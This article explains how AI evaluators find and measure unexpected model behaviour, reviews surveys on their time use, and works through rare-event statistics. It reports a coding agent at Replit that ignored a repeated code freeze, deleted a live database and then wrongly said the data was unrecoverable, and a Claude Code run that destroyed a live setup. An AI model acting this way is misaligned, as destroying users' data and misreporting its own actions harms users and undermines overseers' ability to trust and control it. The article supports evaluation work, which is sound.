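# How AI evaluators find unexpected model behaviour, and how much of their time it takes

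## What an unexpected behaviour is, and the steps by which one is found

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn what it does, how well it does it and what can go wrong. Practitioners, meaning anyone whose job includes such testing, work at companies that develop models, at outside institutes, and in teams that build products on other developers' models. They measure known behaviours, such as how often a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and also look for behaviours that nobody had thought to test for.

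A case from July 2025 shows how far an AI agent's behaviour can depart from its instructions. Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs an online community and events for founders of software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service in which an AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a live system, and by SaaStr's published count had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave things alone. About nine days into the project, the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies.

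When Lemkin questioned it, the agent apologised and said it had "panicked" at some empty query results. It also told him that the data could not be recovered, but the rollback worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and considered "production" an overstatement for a quickly built pet project. Without those records, outsiders can only guess how the agent came to issue the command. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence because the agent was also wrong about the rollback.

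The usual tests for coding agents probably would not have caught this beforehand. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in wide use at the time, gives an agent a reported bug from a public Python project and then runs the project's test suite. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. The benchmark tests whether an agent can repair code, in a setting with no customer records to lose and no owner who has told it to stop.

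In hindsight, it is easy to describe a test that would have caught the deletion. Evaluators would give the agent access to a database of dummy customers, declare a freeze, show the agent a confusing result such as an empty query, and compare the database before and after. None of this is technically hard, but someone has to think of it first. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", which shows that Replit had a rule against it, but not whether it had a test for it.

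### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A pattern in what a model does across inputs, which people can describe; a single output is not enough | Changing stored data after an instruction to change nothing |
| Unexpected behaviour | A behaviour that no existing test, rubric or specification of the evaluator was there to detect | The same pattern, for a team whose tests only check that the code runs |
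| Failure mode | A named kind of undesired behaviour that recurs and that people can recognise in new cases | "Destroys live data during a clean-up" |
| Agent | A language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line | Replit's assistant, which could edit code and query a database |
| Transcript | The full record of one run: prompts, model messages, tool calls and results; also "trace" or "log" | A file with the freeze instruction, the empty query, the delete command and the apology, in order |
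| Rubric | A written definition that says when a behaviour counts as present | "Present if the agent alters stored data after the user has forbidden changes" |
| Judge | A language model that applies a rubric to outputs or transcripts | A second model that marks each of 500 transcripts yes or no |

Anthropic adds the term "outcome" for the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The Replit case shows why the agent's text and the outcome need separate checks, since what the agent wrote about the lost data did not match the state of the backups.

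Under the strict definition, one deleted database is an event and not yet a behaviour. Ignoring a freeze comes closer to being a behaviour because it happened at least twice, though with one user and one project. The Register reports that on 20 July, after Lemkin had gone back to using the service, the agent broke another freeze within seconds of his posting that freezes were impossible to enforce.

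Whether a behaviour is unexpected depends on what a particular person expected. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes one case. Alexey Grigorev was moving a website using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates or destroys whole server setups from a description file. He supplied that file halfway through a clean-up. The file also described a second, live site, and the agent ran a "destroy" operation that wiped both sites, 2.5 years of records and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

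Grigorev had no safeguard against the deletion, so for him it was unexpected. Others already knew of such behaviour, since the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, held reports on Replit. A practitioner can learn about a documented behaviour by reading, but can find one that nobody has described only in the system's own output. Whether the two deletions belong to one failure mode depends on how it is named. "Destroys live data" covers both, while "ignores a freeze" fits only Replit. Tom's Hardware put much of the blame in Grigorev's case on his supervision.

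An unexpected behaviour need not be harmful. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a test problem about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic judged the result better for the user than the answer the test counted as correct. Arize, a software vendor, describes another case in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, its report on the work of an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra. A new model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This was defensible in itself, but it also happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared.

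Evaluators also expect many of the harmful behaviours they find. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had already listed correct transaction amounts as something to check when they ran agents through simulated customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models they tested.

### Discovery and measurement

Measurement is counting how often an already named behaviour occurs. Discovery is the work that has to come before it, noticing the behaviour and giving it a name. One of the formulas in Rabanser and colleagues makes the dependence plain. They define compliance over $N$ tasks as

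$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \emptyset], \qquad v_i \subseteq \mathcal{C}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a list of constraints that the researchers write beforehand (no exposure of personal data, no destructive operations and so on) and $v_i$ is the set of constraints that a judge finds the agent broke on task $i$. The score is the share of tasks with no violation.

Lemkin also complained that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. If $\mathcal{C}$ has no entry about inventing data, such a run has $v_i = \emptyset$ and counts as compliant. Raising $N$ only gives a more precise estimate of a quantity that excludes this behaviour.

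In daily work, evaluators measure known behaviour and discover unexpected behaviour during the same tasks. Anthropic advises teams to read transcripts to check their graders (the logic that scores a run), and adds that this reading often reveals other details of how the agent behaves. This complicates any claim about how evaluators spend their time, because an afternoon of reading transcripts looks the same on a timesheet whether the reader was checking a grader or looking for nothing in particular.

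Anthropic's guide also compares the strengths of different methods. It says that user feedback surfaces problems nobody anticipated, production monitoring catches what synthetic tests miss, and manual reading catches subtle faults that automated checks overlook. It describes automated tests as fast and repeatable, but says they can give false confidence when they don't match real use. This advice comes from experience, not an experiment, but it fits the logic of the formula.

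### Two agents with the same score

Even a behaviour that is easy to name may not show up in an average. In a hypothetical example, two office agents, A and B, each attempt 20 tasks ten times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed, out of 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Where the failures fall | Two tasks fail all ten times | Every task fails one time in ten |
| What the failures are | 20 dates in the wrong format | 19 dates in the wrong format, one deleted customer table |
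| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Chance of passing a random task three times running | 90% | 73% |

Both agents score 90%. A user can learn which two tasks not to give agent A, but has no such way to avoid agent B's failures. Outcome consistency, another measure from Rabanser and colleagues, measures this difference. It averages $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task that always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that passes nine times in ten contributes $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

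The consistency figure does not reflect the deleted table. If "no destructive operations" is one of the constraints, agent B complied in 199 of 200 runs, for a compliance score of 0.995. The paper's combined safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its severity. With the highest severity weight, that is $1 - 0.005 \times 1 = 0.995$ again, which looks excellent. The deletion is apparent only in the separate severity figure, which drops to zero.

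The authors keep safety out of their overall reliability average because the average would hide rare catastrophes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes separate metrics instead of a composite, and testers set a minimum for each before the runs. Both approaches keep a danger visible if it is on the list. If deletion isn't listed, agent B still scores a perfect 1.000 for compliance, and testers can discover the deletion only by opening the right transcript out of 200 or checking the database afterwards.

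### The model and the product

According to The Stack, Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so Anthropic, not Replit, trained the model that issued the command. Testing a model means sending it prompts, perhaps with simulated tools, and examining its responses, whereas testing a product means running everything the customer gets: the model, the instructions and tools around it (the harness, or scaffold), the permissions and the databases.

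Most of the causes SaaStr lists are problems with the product. Development work and live data shared a single database, and nothing in Replit's architecture could enforce a freeze. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why it wrote that a rollback was impossible. Testing Claude Opus 4 by itself would not have revealed any of these problems. But the tendency to run destructive commands against an instruction presumably comes at least partly from the model, so it could appear in other products built on that model.

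Replit also changed the product. Its documentation now describes a project editor that keeps using a development database while the published app uses a production one, so the same bad command should affect test data. Other companies restrict their agents in similar ways. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on interviews to describe agents with read-only access, agents whose changes must pass rule-based checks in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), and agents that reach production systems only through a restricted interface.

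Such limits are sensible, but they make the evaluator's job harder. After a fix of this sort, a product test can find no problem even though the model's tendency is unchanged, and the next team to use the model with looser permissions will have to deal with it. SaaStr also noted that a new planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss code but not change it, still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

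### From an odd event to a decision

Five steps lead from a behaviour that nobody was looking for to a decision about it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the behaviour out | A system and situations to put it in: prompts, tasks, simulated users, real traffic | Transcripts and outcomes, a few of which contain the behaviour |
| Notice it | Those transcripts and outcomes, and a reader or a program that can tell what is odd | Marked passages with a note on each |
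| Name and group it | The marked passages | A named behaviour and a draft rubric |
| Confirm and count it | The rubric, fresh runs, and judges or human readers | A rate under stated conditions, or the news that the finding was an artefact |
| Act on it | The rate, the severity and whatever is known of the cause | A fix, a warning, a delayed release, a new test |

In the Replit case, a paying customer carried out the first step by accident. Testers who attempt it deliberately may not succeed. If agent B deletes a table once in 200 runs, an evaluator who runs each of the 20 tasks once has only about a 10% chance of seeing a deletion.

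Noticing took no skill, since a missing database is hard to overlook. Four thousand plausible people who don't exist would be easier to miss.

Accounts differed on what to call the behaviour. SaaStr described it as deception, the AI Incident Database described it as unauthorised destructive commands, and The Stack suspected a user who hadn't read the manual. The name affects how the behaviour is later measured. Someone who starts from "deception" will write a rubric about false statements, while someone who starts from "destructive commands" will compare databases before and after.

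Little of the fourth step happened in public. Outsiders had no prompts or transcript to rerun, and none of the published accounts gives a rate. Replit still announced its changes within 72 hours, which seems right, because separate databases are worth having however often the agent deletes one. But with Buleandra's LIMIT clauses, acting on the first reading would have been a mistake, because a team might have switched models for an apparent improvement that came largely from a bug.

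Evaluators can add the result of the last step to their ordinary tests. Anthropic recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures enough to begin with. Once the suite includes the freeze test, a deletion during a freeze is no longer an unexpected behaviour for that team, and they only have to count how often it happens.

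## What interviews and surveys show about the time spent on discovery

A search found no interview study, diary study or time log reporting what share of their hours AI evaluators spend finding behaviours they weren't looking for. Such a study may still exist, for instance inside a company that hasn't published it. People may assume that discovery takes up most of an evaluator's time because noticing a new behaviour usually takes a person, while software can do most of the counting once a behaviour has a name.

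Researchers have spent years studying how software developers use their time, so it is odd that there is so little data on how AI evaluators use theirs. *Time Warp* (2025), which compares developers' ideal and actual weeks, reviews earlier studies that used surveys, interviews, direct observation and programs that track computer use. For AI evaluators, there are only interviews and surveys about methods and complaints, plus one estimate of hours from two consultants.

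### What researchers have asked

The interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) came closest to this subject. The researchers held hour-long interviews, in Korean, with five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. They wanted to know how teams discover, diagnose and address failures, not how long it took. Even if all five had given a number of hours, the sample would be too small to estimate the percentage of time spent on discovery.

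In a larger interview study, *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 practitioners for 45 to 60 minutes each. Their list of topics covered current practices, regular difficulties, changes in strategy, organisational factors and tools. It didn't include how practitioners divide their time, though some may have brought it up.

*Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed practitioners with 47 questions, received 306 responses, and concentrated on 86 systems that were already in use or in a pilot. It reports that 74% of these deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. This figure is a share of systems, so it doesn't measure how much time people spend on evaluation. A team whose only check is one expert looking over ten outputs counts the same as a team with six full-time reviewers. The researchers also advise readers to treat their results as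 qualitative evidence about practice, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### The 76.6% from Microsoft

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) studied teams at Microsoft that build language models into products. It contains the figure most likely to mislead readers looking for the share of time spent on discovery. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 engineers, managers, data scientists and researchers, then wrote a survey to find out how common the interviewees' problems and solutions were.

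Nobody had a list of the people at Microsoft who worked on language-model features, so the researchers emailed 12,878 people, including anyone who had contributed to a code repository that contained language-model code. They received 977 automatic out-of-office replies. Only 332 people responded to the survey, under 3%, and 182 of them answered the part about language models. That is 1.4% of everyone emailed, although many of the others had presumably never worked on a language-model feature.

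The researchers asked people whether they agreed with statements about problems, how hard they found certain activities, and which techniques they had tried. Answers like these can show how common a complaint is, but not how many hours people spend.

In a survey by Nahar and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents mentioned spending manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise this as "teams spend 76.6% of effort on manual testing", but the survey didn't measure how much of their effort teams spent on manual work.

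A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let $p$ be the share of people who do any manual testing and $m$ the average share of effort that those people put into it. If everyone else does none, the average over the whole group is

$$\text{average share of effort} = p \times m$$

If the 76.6% of respondents who reported manual effort spent 5% of their time on manual testing, it would take about 4% of the group's total effort. If they spent 30%, it would take 23%. It would take 76.6% only if they did nothing else all week, which can't be right for these teams. One engineer said in an interview that most of their team's offline evaluation (testing on stored examples, away from live users) was heavily automated, and 29.6% of survey respondents had tried running such evaluations on a schedule.

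In the same summary, Van der Maden and colleagues also reverse the meaning of a second figure. They write that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms, but the original table gives 36.3% for the complaint that teams lack proper mechanisms or use them inconsistently. A third figure, 46.5% for choosing metrics ad hoc, matches the original. The paper's own interviews don't depend on these figures, which appear in its background section, but people tend to copy numbers like "76.6% of effort".

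Even an accurate figure for manual testing time would combine measurement with discovery. Much of the manual effort that Nahar and colleagues describe goes into judging subjective qualities such as fluency and consistency. Someone who reads 200 summaries to score each for fluency is measuring by hand, though they might notice something strange along the way.

### What else takes up time

Respondents at Microsoft had plenty of complaints besides manual work, and most of these have little to do with looking for new behaviour.

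The most common problem, reported by 65.6% of respondents, was that language-model judges were unreliable, so people often had to try several times to tell whether a failure was real or the judge had been erratic. Judges may still save more time than they waste. About half of respondents (50.6%) had tried them, and only 3.3% had tried them without finding them useful. Some teams let a judge do the first pass and have a person check its verdicts.

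Infrastructure was a problem for 43.1% of respondents. An engineer described a dashboard, run by another team, that would turn out to have no data for the past two weeks. Someone then had to find a person who could explain why. Synthetic test data, the invented examples that teams use when they have little access to real ones, was a problem for 42.1%. Model migration, which means replacing the model underneath a product with another, was difficult for 40.4%. A manager said that after a new model or even a changed prompt, "you have to go through everything again".

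These four figures and the 76.6% for manual effort add up to 267.8%. The total can exceed 100% because the figures are shares of people, each of whom may have several complaints, rather than shares of a person's working time.

The order of the percentages also doesn't show which problem takes the most hours. A judge that wastes ten minutes of every eight-hour day would take about 2% of a person's time, while a month-long migration twice a year would take about 17%. A survey that counts complaints could still easily rank the judge first.

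The study's closest item to unexpected behaviour is about bugs that reached customers because testing had missed unusual cases. Nahar and colleagues list ten interviewees who raised it, one of whom had seen a feature print out its entire instructions. They give no survey percentage, so we don't know how many of the 182 participants had similar experiences. They also don't report whether anyone had been looking for such problems beforehand.

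Privacy rules also prevent some teams from reading transcripts. One interviewee said that all the commercial data were "eyes off", meaning that developers couldn't read what customers typed or what the model answered. Such a team may spend very few hours reading transcripts, however badly it needs to. So even a reliable time log would record only how much discovery people do under their current rules and deadlines, which may be much less than the product requires.

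### The consultants' estimate

The only figure about time comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who advise companies on evaluating AI products and teach a course on it. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a list of questions and answers from that course, they write that in the projects they have worked on, "we've spent 60-80% of our development time on error analysis and evaluation". An earlier copy on hamel.dev gives the same range.

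Error analysis here means reading transcripts and sorting the failures in them. The range is the share of development time spent on error analysis and evaluation together. Development time also includes writing the product's code. The range doesn't separate time spent finding new failures from time spent counting old ones.

The estimate draws on considerable experience. According to an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, the workflow has been used at a company called NurtureBoss and at over 40 others. But Husain and Shankar don't list the projects behind the 60–80% figure or the hours spent on each, and it isn't clear whether the figure comes from time records or from memory. They introduce their answers as sharp opinions, not universal truths. They also have a commercial interest in people taking evaluation seriously, which is a reason to want records,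 though not a reason to think the figure is false.

For a minimum setup, they suggest that a team spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs whenever it makes a significant change. With one such change every working day, that is two and a half hours a week, or about 6% of a 40-hour week, compared with 24 to 32 hours at 60–80%. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is a minimum for teams that are starting out and the higher one describes whole projects with paid specialists. But the range is so wide that an estimate of evaluation time means little without knowing which team it describes.

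Husain and Shankar's recommendations also suggest that measurement could take up a fair part of the time. For each failure mode that needs a language-model judge, they advise labelling 100 to 200 examples to check the judge against a person. At the reading pace above (36 to 90 seconds per output), this takes one to five hours, so six failure modes would need 6 to 30 hours of labelling, all of it on behaviours the team has already identified. Teams can reduce this by reusing examples they labelled earlier, and Husain and Shankar advise building judges only for failures that justify the effort.

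The table sets out what each percentage refers to.

| Figure | Who supplied it | What was counted | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.6%, manual effort | Microsoft staff, in Nahar and colleagues | People who reported manual effort | People who answered the question |
| 65.6%, unreliable judges | The same survey | People who reported the problem | People who answered the question |
| 43.1%, infrastructure | The same survey | People who reported the problem | People who answered the question |
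| 42.1%, synthetic test data | The same survey | People who reported the problem | People who answered the question |
| 40.4%, model migration | The same survey | People who reported the problem | People who answered the question |
| 74%, human evaluation | Builders of agents, in *Measuring Agents in Production* | Systems that depend mainly on human evaluation | Deployed systems with an answer, 86 at most |
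| 60–80%, error analysis and evaluation | Husain and Shankar, on hamel.dev | Their own time | Development time on their projects |

None of the five percentages in the Microsoft rows can be based on exactly 182 people. For example, 76.6% falls between 139 people (76.4%) and 140 people (76.9%). Presumably some people skipped some questions.

### How far this supports "most of the time"

Only the last row could support a claim about time, and only with one more number, the fraction $d$ of error analysis and evaluation time that is spent on discovery. If $E$ is the share of development time spent on error analysis and evaluation, discovery takes $E \times d$ of development time. Discovery takes most of evaluators' time if $d > 0.5$, but we can't work out $d$ from knowing that $E$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. For discovery to take most of the whole project's time, $d$ would have to be above 0.83 if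 $E$ is 0.6, or above 0.625 if $E$ is 0.8.

Husain and Shankar tell readers to expect to spend most of their effort understanding failures by looking at data, and less of it building automated checks. This is the best support for the claim in any of these sources, but it is still an expectation passed on to students. "Understanding failures" is also broader than discovery, since it includes reading twenty more cases of a failure that the team named last month.

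Manual work is common in evaluating AI products, and error analysis and evaluation took more than half of the development time on the projects of two experienced consultants. Discovery plausibly takes most of the evaluation time for some teams, perhaps for many, but nobody has shown that it does, or that it takes only a little. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who build products, so we can infer almost nothing from it about outside institutes and specialist teams at model developers, whose whole job may be to look for problems and who could have a much higher $d$.

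### Memory and volunteers

If researchers asked evaluators how much time they spend on discovery, there would be good reason to doubt the answers. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary software development. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) monitored 2,443 software engineers over two and a half years through add-ons to the programs in which they wrote code. One add-on included a questionnaire about how much of their time people thought they spent on testing, and then logged each stretch of reading, typing and running tests.

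Users estimated that they spent about 50% of their time on testing, on average, but the logs showed 28%. In an earlier study by the same researchers, students spent 9% of their time on testing and overestimated it threefold.

The true gap may be smaller. The add-on recorded only what happened inside the code editor, so it missed tests that people ran by hand, on a command line or on a separate server. People also gave their estimates when they registered a project, so the estimates are partly forecasts. Still, closing a gap of 22 percentage points would take a lot of unrecorded testing.

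Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a famous 1975 book on software projects, that testing takes half of development time. Decades later, the programmers' average guess was almost exactly the same. Beller and colleagues call such beliefs folklore, and some of the programmers may have been repeating a common belief in their trade. The same could happen when evaluators report how much time they spend on discovery. An evaluator who was taught that reading data is the most important part of the job might well report that it takes up most of the week.

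If Husain and Shankar overestimated by the same factor as those programmers, their estimate of 60–80% would fall to roughly 34–45%. There is no particular reason to apply that correction, because they were describing different work and may have kept better records. But researchers have observed errors of this size, and one could change the estimate this much.

Researchers also had trouble with this sort of question in a more recent survey. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, mainly about how much value AI tools add to their work (METR, 2026). It also asked how they divided their working time among activities. The researchers flagged anyone whose answers added up to at least 150% of working time, even when each answer was taken at its lowest possible value. These impossible totals were by far the most common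 flaw in the data.

Some of these answers may be careless, and participants complained that the survey was long. But many activities also overlap, so a person who reads a transcript while fixing a prompt could reasonably count the same hour as both testing and coding.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. When METR asked three questions about the value that AI tools add, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, but when it asked about speed, the median was 3 times. In earlier work, METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. Both results concern technical people judging their own work. Neither is about evaluation, but evaluators are probably not much better at such judgments.

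The people and companies in these studies may not be representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, even though METR paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200. The response rate at Microsoft was under 3%. The sample in *Measuring Agents in Production* probably leans toward the researchers' professional networks, as they acknowledge. The companies Husain and Shankar know are those that wanted help with evaluation, and they may have had unusually messy products or unusually careful managers.

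People who respond to these interviews and surveys may differ from those who don't, and it isn't clear whether this makes the reported time spent on discovery too high or too low. Evaluators who are fed up with reading outputs by hand may welcome a chance to complain about it, but those with the most outputs to read may be too busy to respond. More responses from the same kinds of people wouldn't show how they differ from those who didn't respond.

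### Where discovery ends and debugging begins

Even if evaluators remembered their time perfectly and everyone responded, they would still have to decide which hours count as discovery. Husain and Shankar compare evaluation to debugging, which nobody budgets for separately because it is part of writing software. They add that many problems found through error analysis are simple bugs that a team fixes immediately. On such a team, the same person may find a problem, work out its cause and fix it in one sitting.

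A hypothetical engineer spends four hours working on an online shop's support agent. For 80 minutes she reads transcripts to check whether a judge has marked them correctly, and in one of them she notices that the agent has promised a discount that doesn't exist. She spends 40 minutes looking for similar cases and writing a description of the problem, and another 30 rerunning prompts to see whether the problem recurs. She then spends 50 minutes tracing it to an outdated document, and 40 replacing the document and testing the result.

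Discovery took 40 of the 240 minutes, or 17%, if it includes only the search for similar cases and the description. It took 50% if it also includes the reading during which she noticed the discount, and 83% if the reruns and the diagnosis count too, as part of understanding the failure. She could honestly give any of the three answers. If she had found nothing odd in the first 80 minutes, which she spent reading, she would probably have counted that time as checking the judge.

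Automatic logging of the kind Beller and colleagues used would not solve this, because a log, like a timesheet, doesn't record what the evaluator was looking for. Researchers could instead contact evaluators at random moments and ask what they are doing and whether they are looking for a particular behaviour. They would need to do this for months, because a team may have to go through everything again in an otherwise quiet week if the model changes.

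Some useful data may already exist. METR says it lacked the capacity to analyse parts of its survey, including the answers about how people allocate their working time. In a February post, before the survey was finished, METR (2026) also described plans to combine carefully chosen questions with information on time use. However, METR is studying how much AI tools speed up technical work, so its categories may not separate evaluation from other work, let alone discovery from measurement.

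## Why finding a behaviour costs more than counting it

Without time records, we can only estimate how much reading it takes to find a behaviour that nobody has named, and how much less it takes once someone has named it. These estimates use assumed reading times and error rates.

### Reading until something turns up

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of an agent's transcripts, and each transcript is an independent draw. A single transcript lacks the behaviour with probability $1-p$, and $n$ transcripts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

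$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If the behaviour appears in one transcript in 500, someone who reads 100 transcripts has a chance of $1-0.998^{100}$, or about 18%, of seeing it. To raise that to 95%, $(1-p)^n$ has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998} \approx 1{,}497$$

At five minutes each, 1,500 transcripts take 125 hours, or just over three 40-hour weeks.

Readers also miss some instances of the behaviour. A reader who notices only half of them will spot it in one transcript in 1,000, which doubles the reading time to about 250 hours.

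| Behaviour appears in | Transcripts for a 95% chance | Hours at five minutes each | Hours if the reader notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 125 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 | 4,993 |

Five minutes may be too long to spend on a chatbot's answer and too short for an agent's run of several hours. Husain and Shankar's advice implies 36 to 90 seconds per output, so the 1,500 outputs would take 15 to 38 hours at that pace.

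The doubling assumes that the reader's misses are random. If she mistakes Replit's 4,000 fictional people for real customers, she will make that mistake every time, and more reading won't help.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts resemble real use. If an agent deletes databases only during a code freeze, and one user in 500 declares a freeze, $p$ is at most 1/500 in real use and zero in a test set without freezes. The evaluator then needs a different test set but can't tell that from the transcripts.

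### Once the behaviour has a name

Now suppose the evaluator already has a name and a rubric for the behaviour, and a judge applies the rubric to the same 1,500 transcripts. About three contain the behaviour. If the judge catches all three and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a person has to read about 18 transcripts, which takes an hour and a half.

Someone has to build the judge first. Labelling the 100 to 200 examples that Husain and Shankar advise takes 8 to 17 hours at five minutes each, which brings the total to 10 to 18 hours, still far below 125. The total would be somewhat higher in practice, because 200 transcripts picked at random would probably contain no instance of such a rare behaviour, so the evaluator would have to find or write some.

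A judge with a false-alarm rate of 20% would leave about 300 transcripts to read, or 25 hours' work. Three instances are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, because they are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 170. To estimate it to within about 20%, the evaluator needs roughly 100 instances, which would take about 50,000 transcripts to find. The judge with the 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 600 of them, which would take 50 hours to read, compared with more than 4,000 hours without a judge.

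### What a clean batch rules out

If a reader reads $n$ transcripts and finds no instance, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common the behaviour is. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rate could still be 3% after 100 clean transcripts, or 0.2% after 1,500. If the reader notices only half of the instances, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

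These are 95% limits, so some of them will be wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) includes a test of a random scheduling policy with an exact success rate of 1 in 70. The policy failed in all 256 runs, an outcome with a 2.5% probability. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.17%, slightly below the true rate of 1.43%. The bootstrap, a common resampling method, did worse. It gave an error margin of zero, because resampling a column of zeros produces only zeros.

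Software can make this mistake less likely. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates how many records match a criterion, proposes showing "fewer than" some figure when a sample contains no match. Published results often omit even the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% with no denominator and no rounding convention doesn't establish that the count was zero.

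A test that finds no misbehaviour is stronger evidence against common problems than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the difference for 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If none of them produces misbehaviour, the odds that the model misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts rather than 1% rise by a factor of nearly 14. The odds that it misbehaves on 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, uses this to defend safety benchmarks against people who call them worthless, and the defence seems fair for common problems. But the calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent, and 520 rewordings of a few requests would provide much weaker evidence.

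### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

A reader has usually found some failures by this stage and wants to know whether others remain. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking, addresses this. If a reader has recorded $N$ failures, and $N_1$ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next failure is a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

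Evaluators were recently surprised by each kind of failure they have seen only once, so the share of failures that belong to these kinds indicates how often new kinds are still turning up.

Suppose an evaluator reads 400 transcripts and records 60 failures, at most one per transcript. They fall into 14 kinds, six of which she has seen only once. The next failure has about a 6/60 or 10% chance of being a new kind, and the next transcript has about a 6/400 or 1.5% chance of containing one. She can therefore expect to read 67 more transcripts to find a new kind, which takes about five and a half hours at five minutes each. If she has read 1,600 transcripts and again has six kinds seen only once, she can expect to read 267 more, which takes about 22 hours.

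The result depends on how she sorts the failures. If two of the six are "invents a discount" and "invents a delivery date", she might merge them into one kind, "invents a policy", which has then occurred twice. That leaves four kinds seen once, and the result falls from 10% to 6.7% although the agent hasn't changed.

Software testers use the same estimate for fuzzing, in which a program receives huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program's code as a new species. Twelve hours into one campaign, the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. A computer can keep searching at that rate because it detects new paths automatically. A person who spent five minutes on each input would need about 12,000 hours to find the next one.

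*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even a tester who has seen no errors can use the estimate, because the chance of seeing something new is an upper bound on the chance of seeing a new error. An evaluator could try this with kinds of ordinary behaviour, but would first have to sort all the ordinary behaviour into kinds, which is more work than noting failures.

### Severity, and when to stop

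Neither calculation accounts for severity. The limit of 1 in 500 after 1,500 clean transcripts is the same for a misplaced comma as for a deleted customer table. In a product that handles 10,000 runs a day, that limit would allow up to 20 of either each day. The evaluator's 10% chance of a new kind of failure also doesn't indicate how bad that failure would be.

The failures an evaluator hasn't seen can easily matter more than those she has. A failure that costs $1 and happens once in 20 runs costs five cents per run on average. One that costs $100,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs costs $10 per run on average, and it has an 86% chance of not appearing in 1,500 transcripts.

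A search for new behaviours has no natural stopping point. Someone counting a known behaviour can stop once the estimate is precise enough for the decision at hand, but for someone searching for new ones, the chance of having missed something shrinks without ever reaching zero. Halving the rule-of-three limit takes twice as much reading. To decide whether another week is worthwhile, the evaluator would need to know how much harm could come from failures nobody has seen. *STADS* leaves the choice to the tester, who can stop when the remaining risk seems acceptable.

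*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a widely used model receives a million queries a day, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million occurs once a day on average. People would need to read for about 250,000 hours to have a 95% chance of finding it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events developers never observed will become prominent after release because models are used so heavily.

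### Criteria drift

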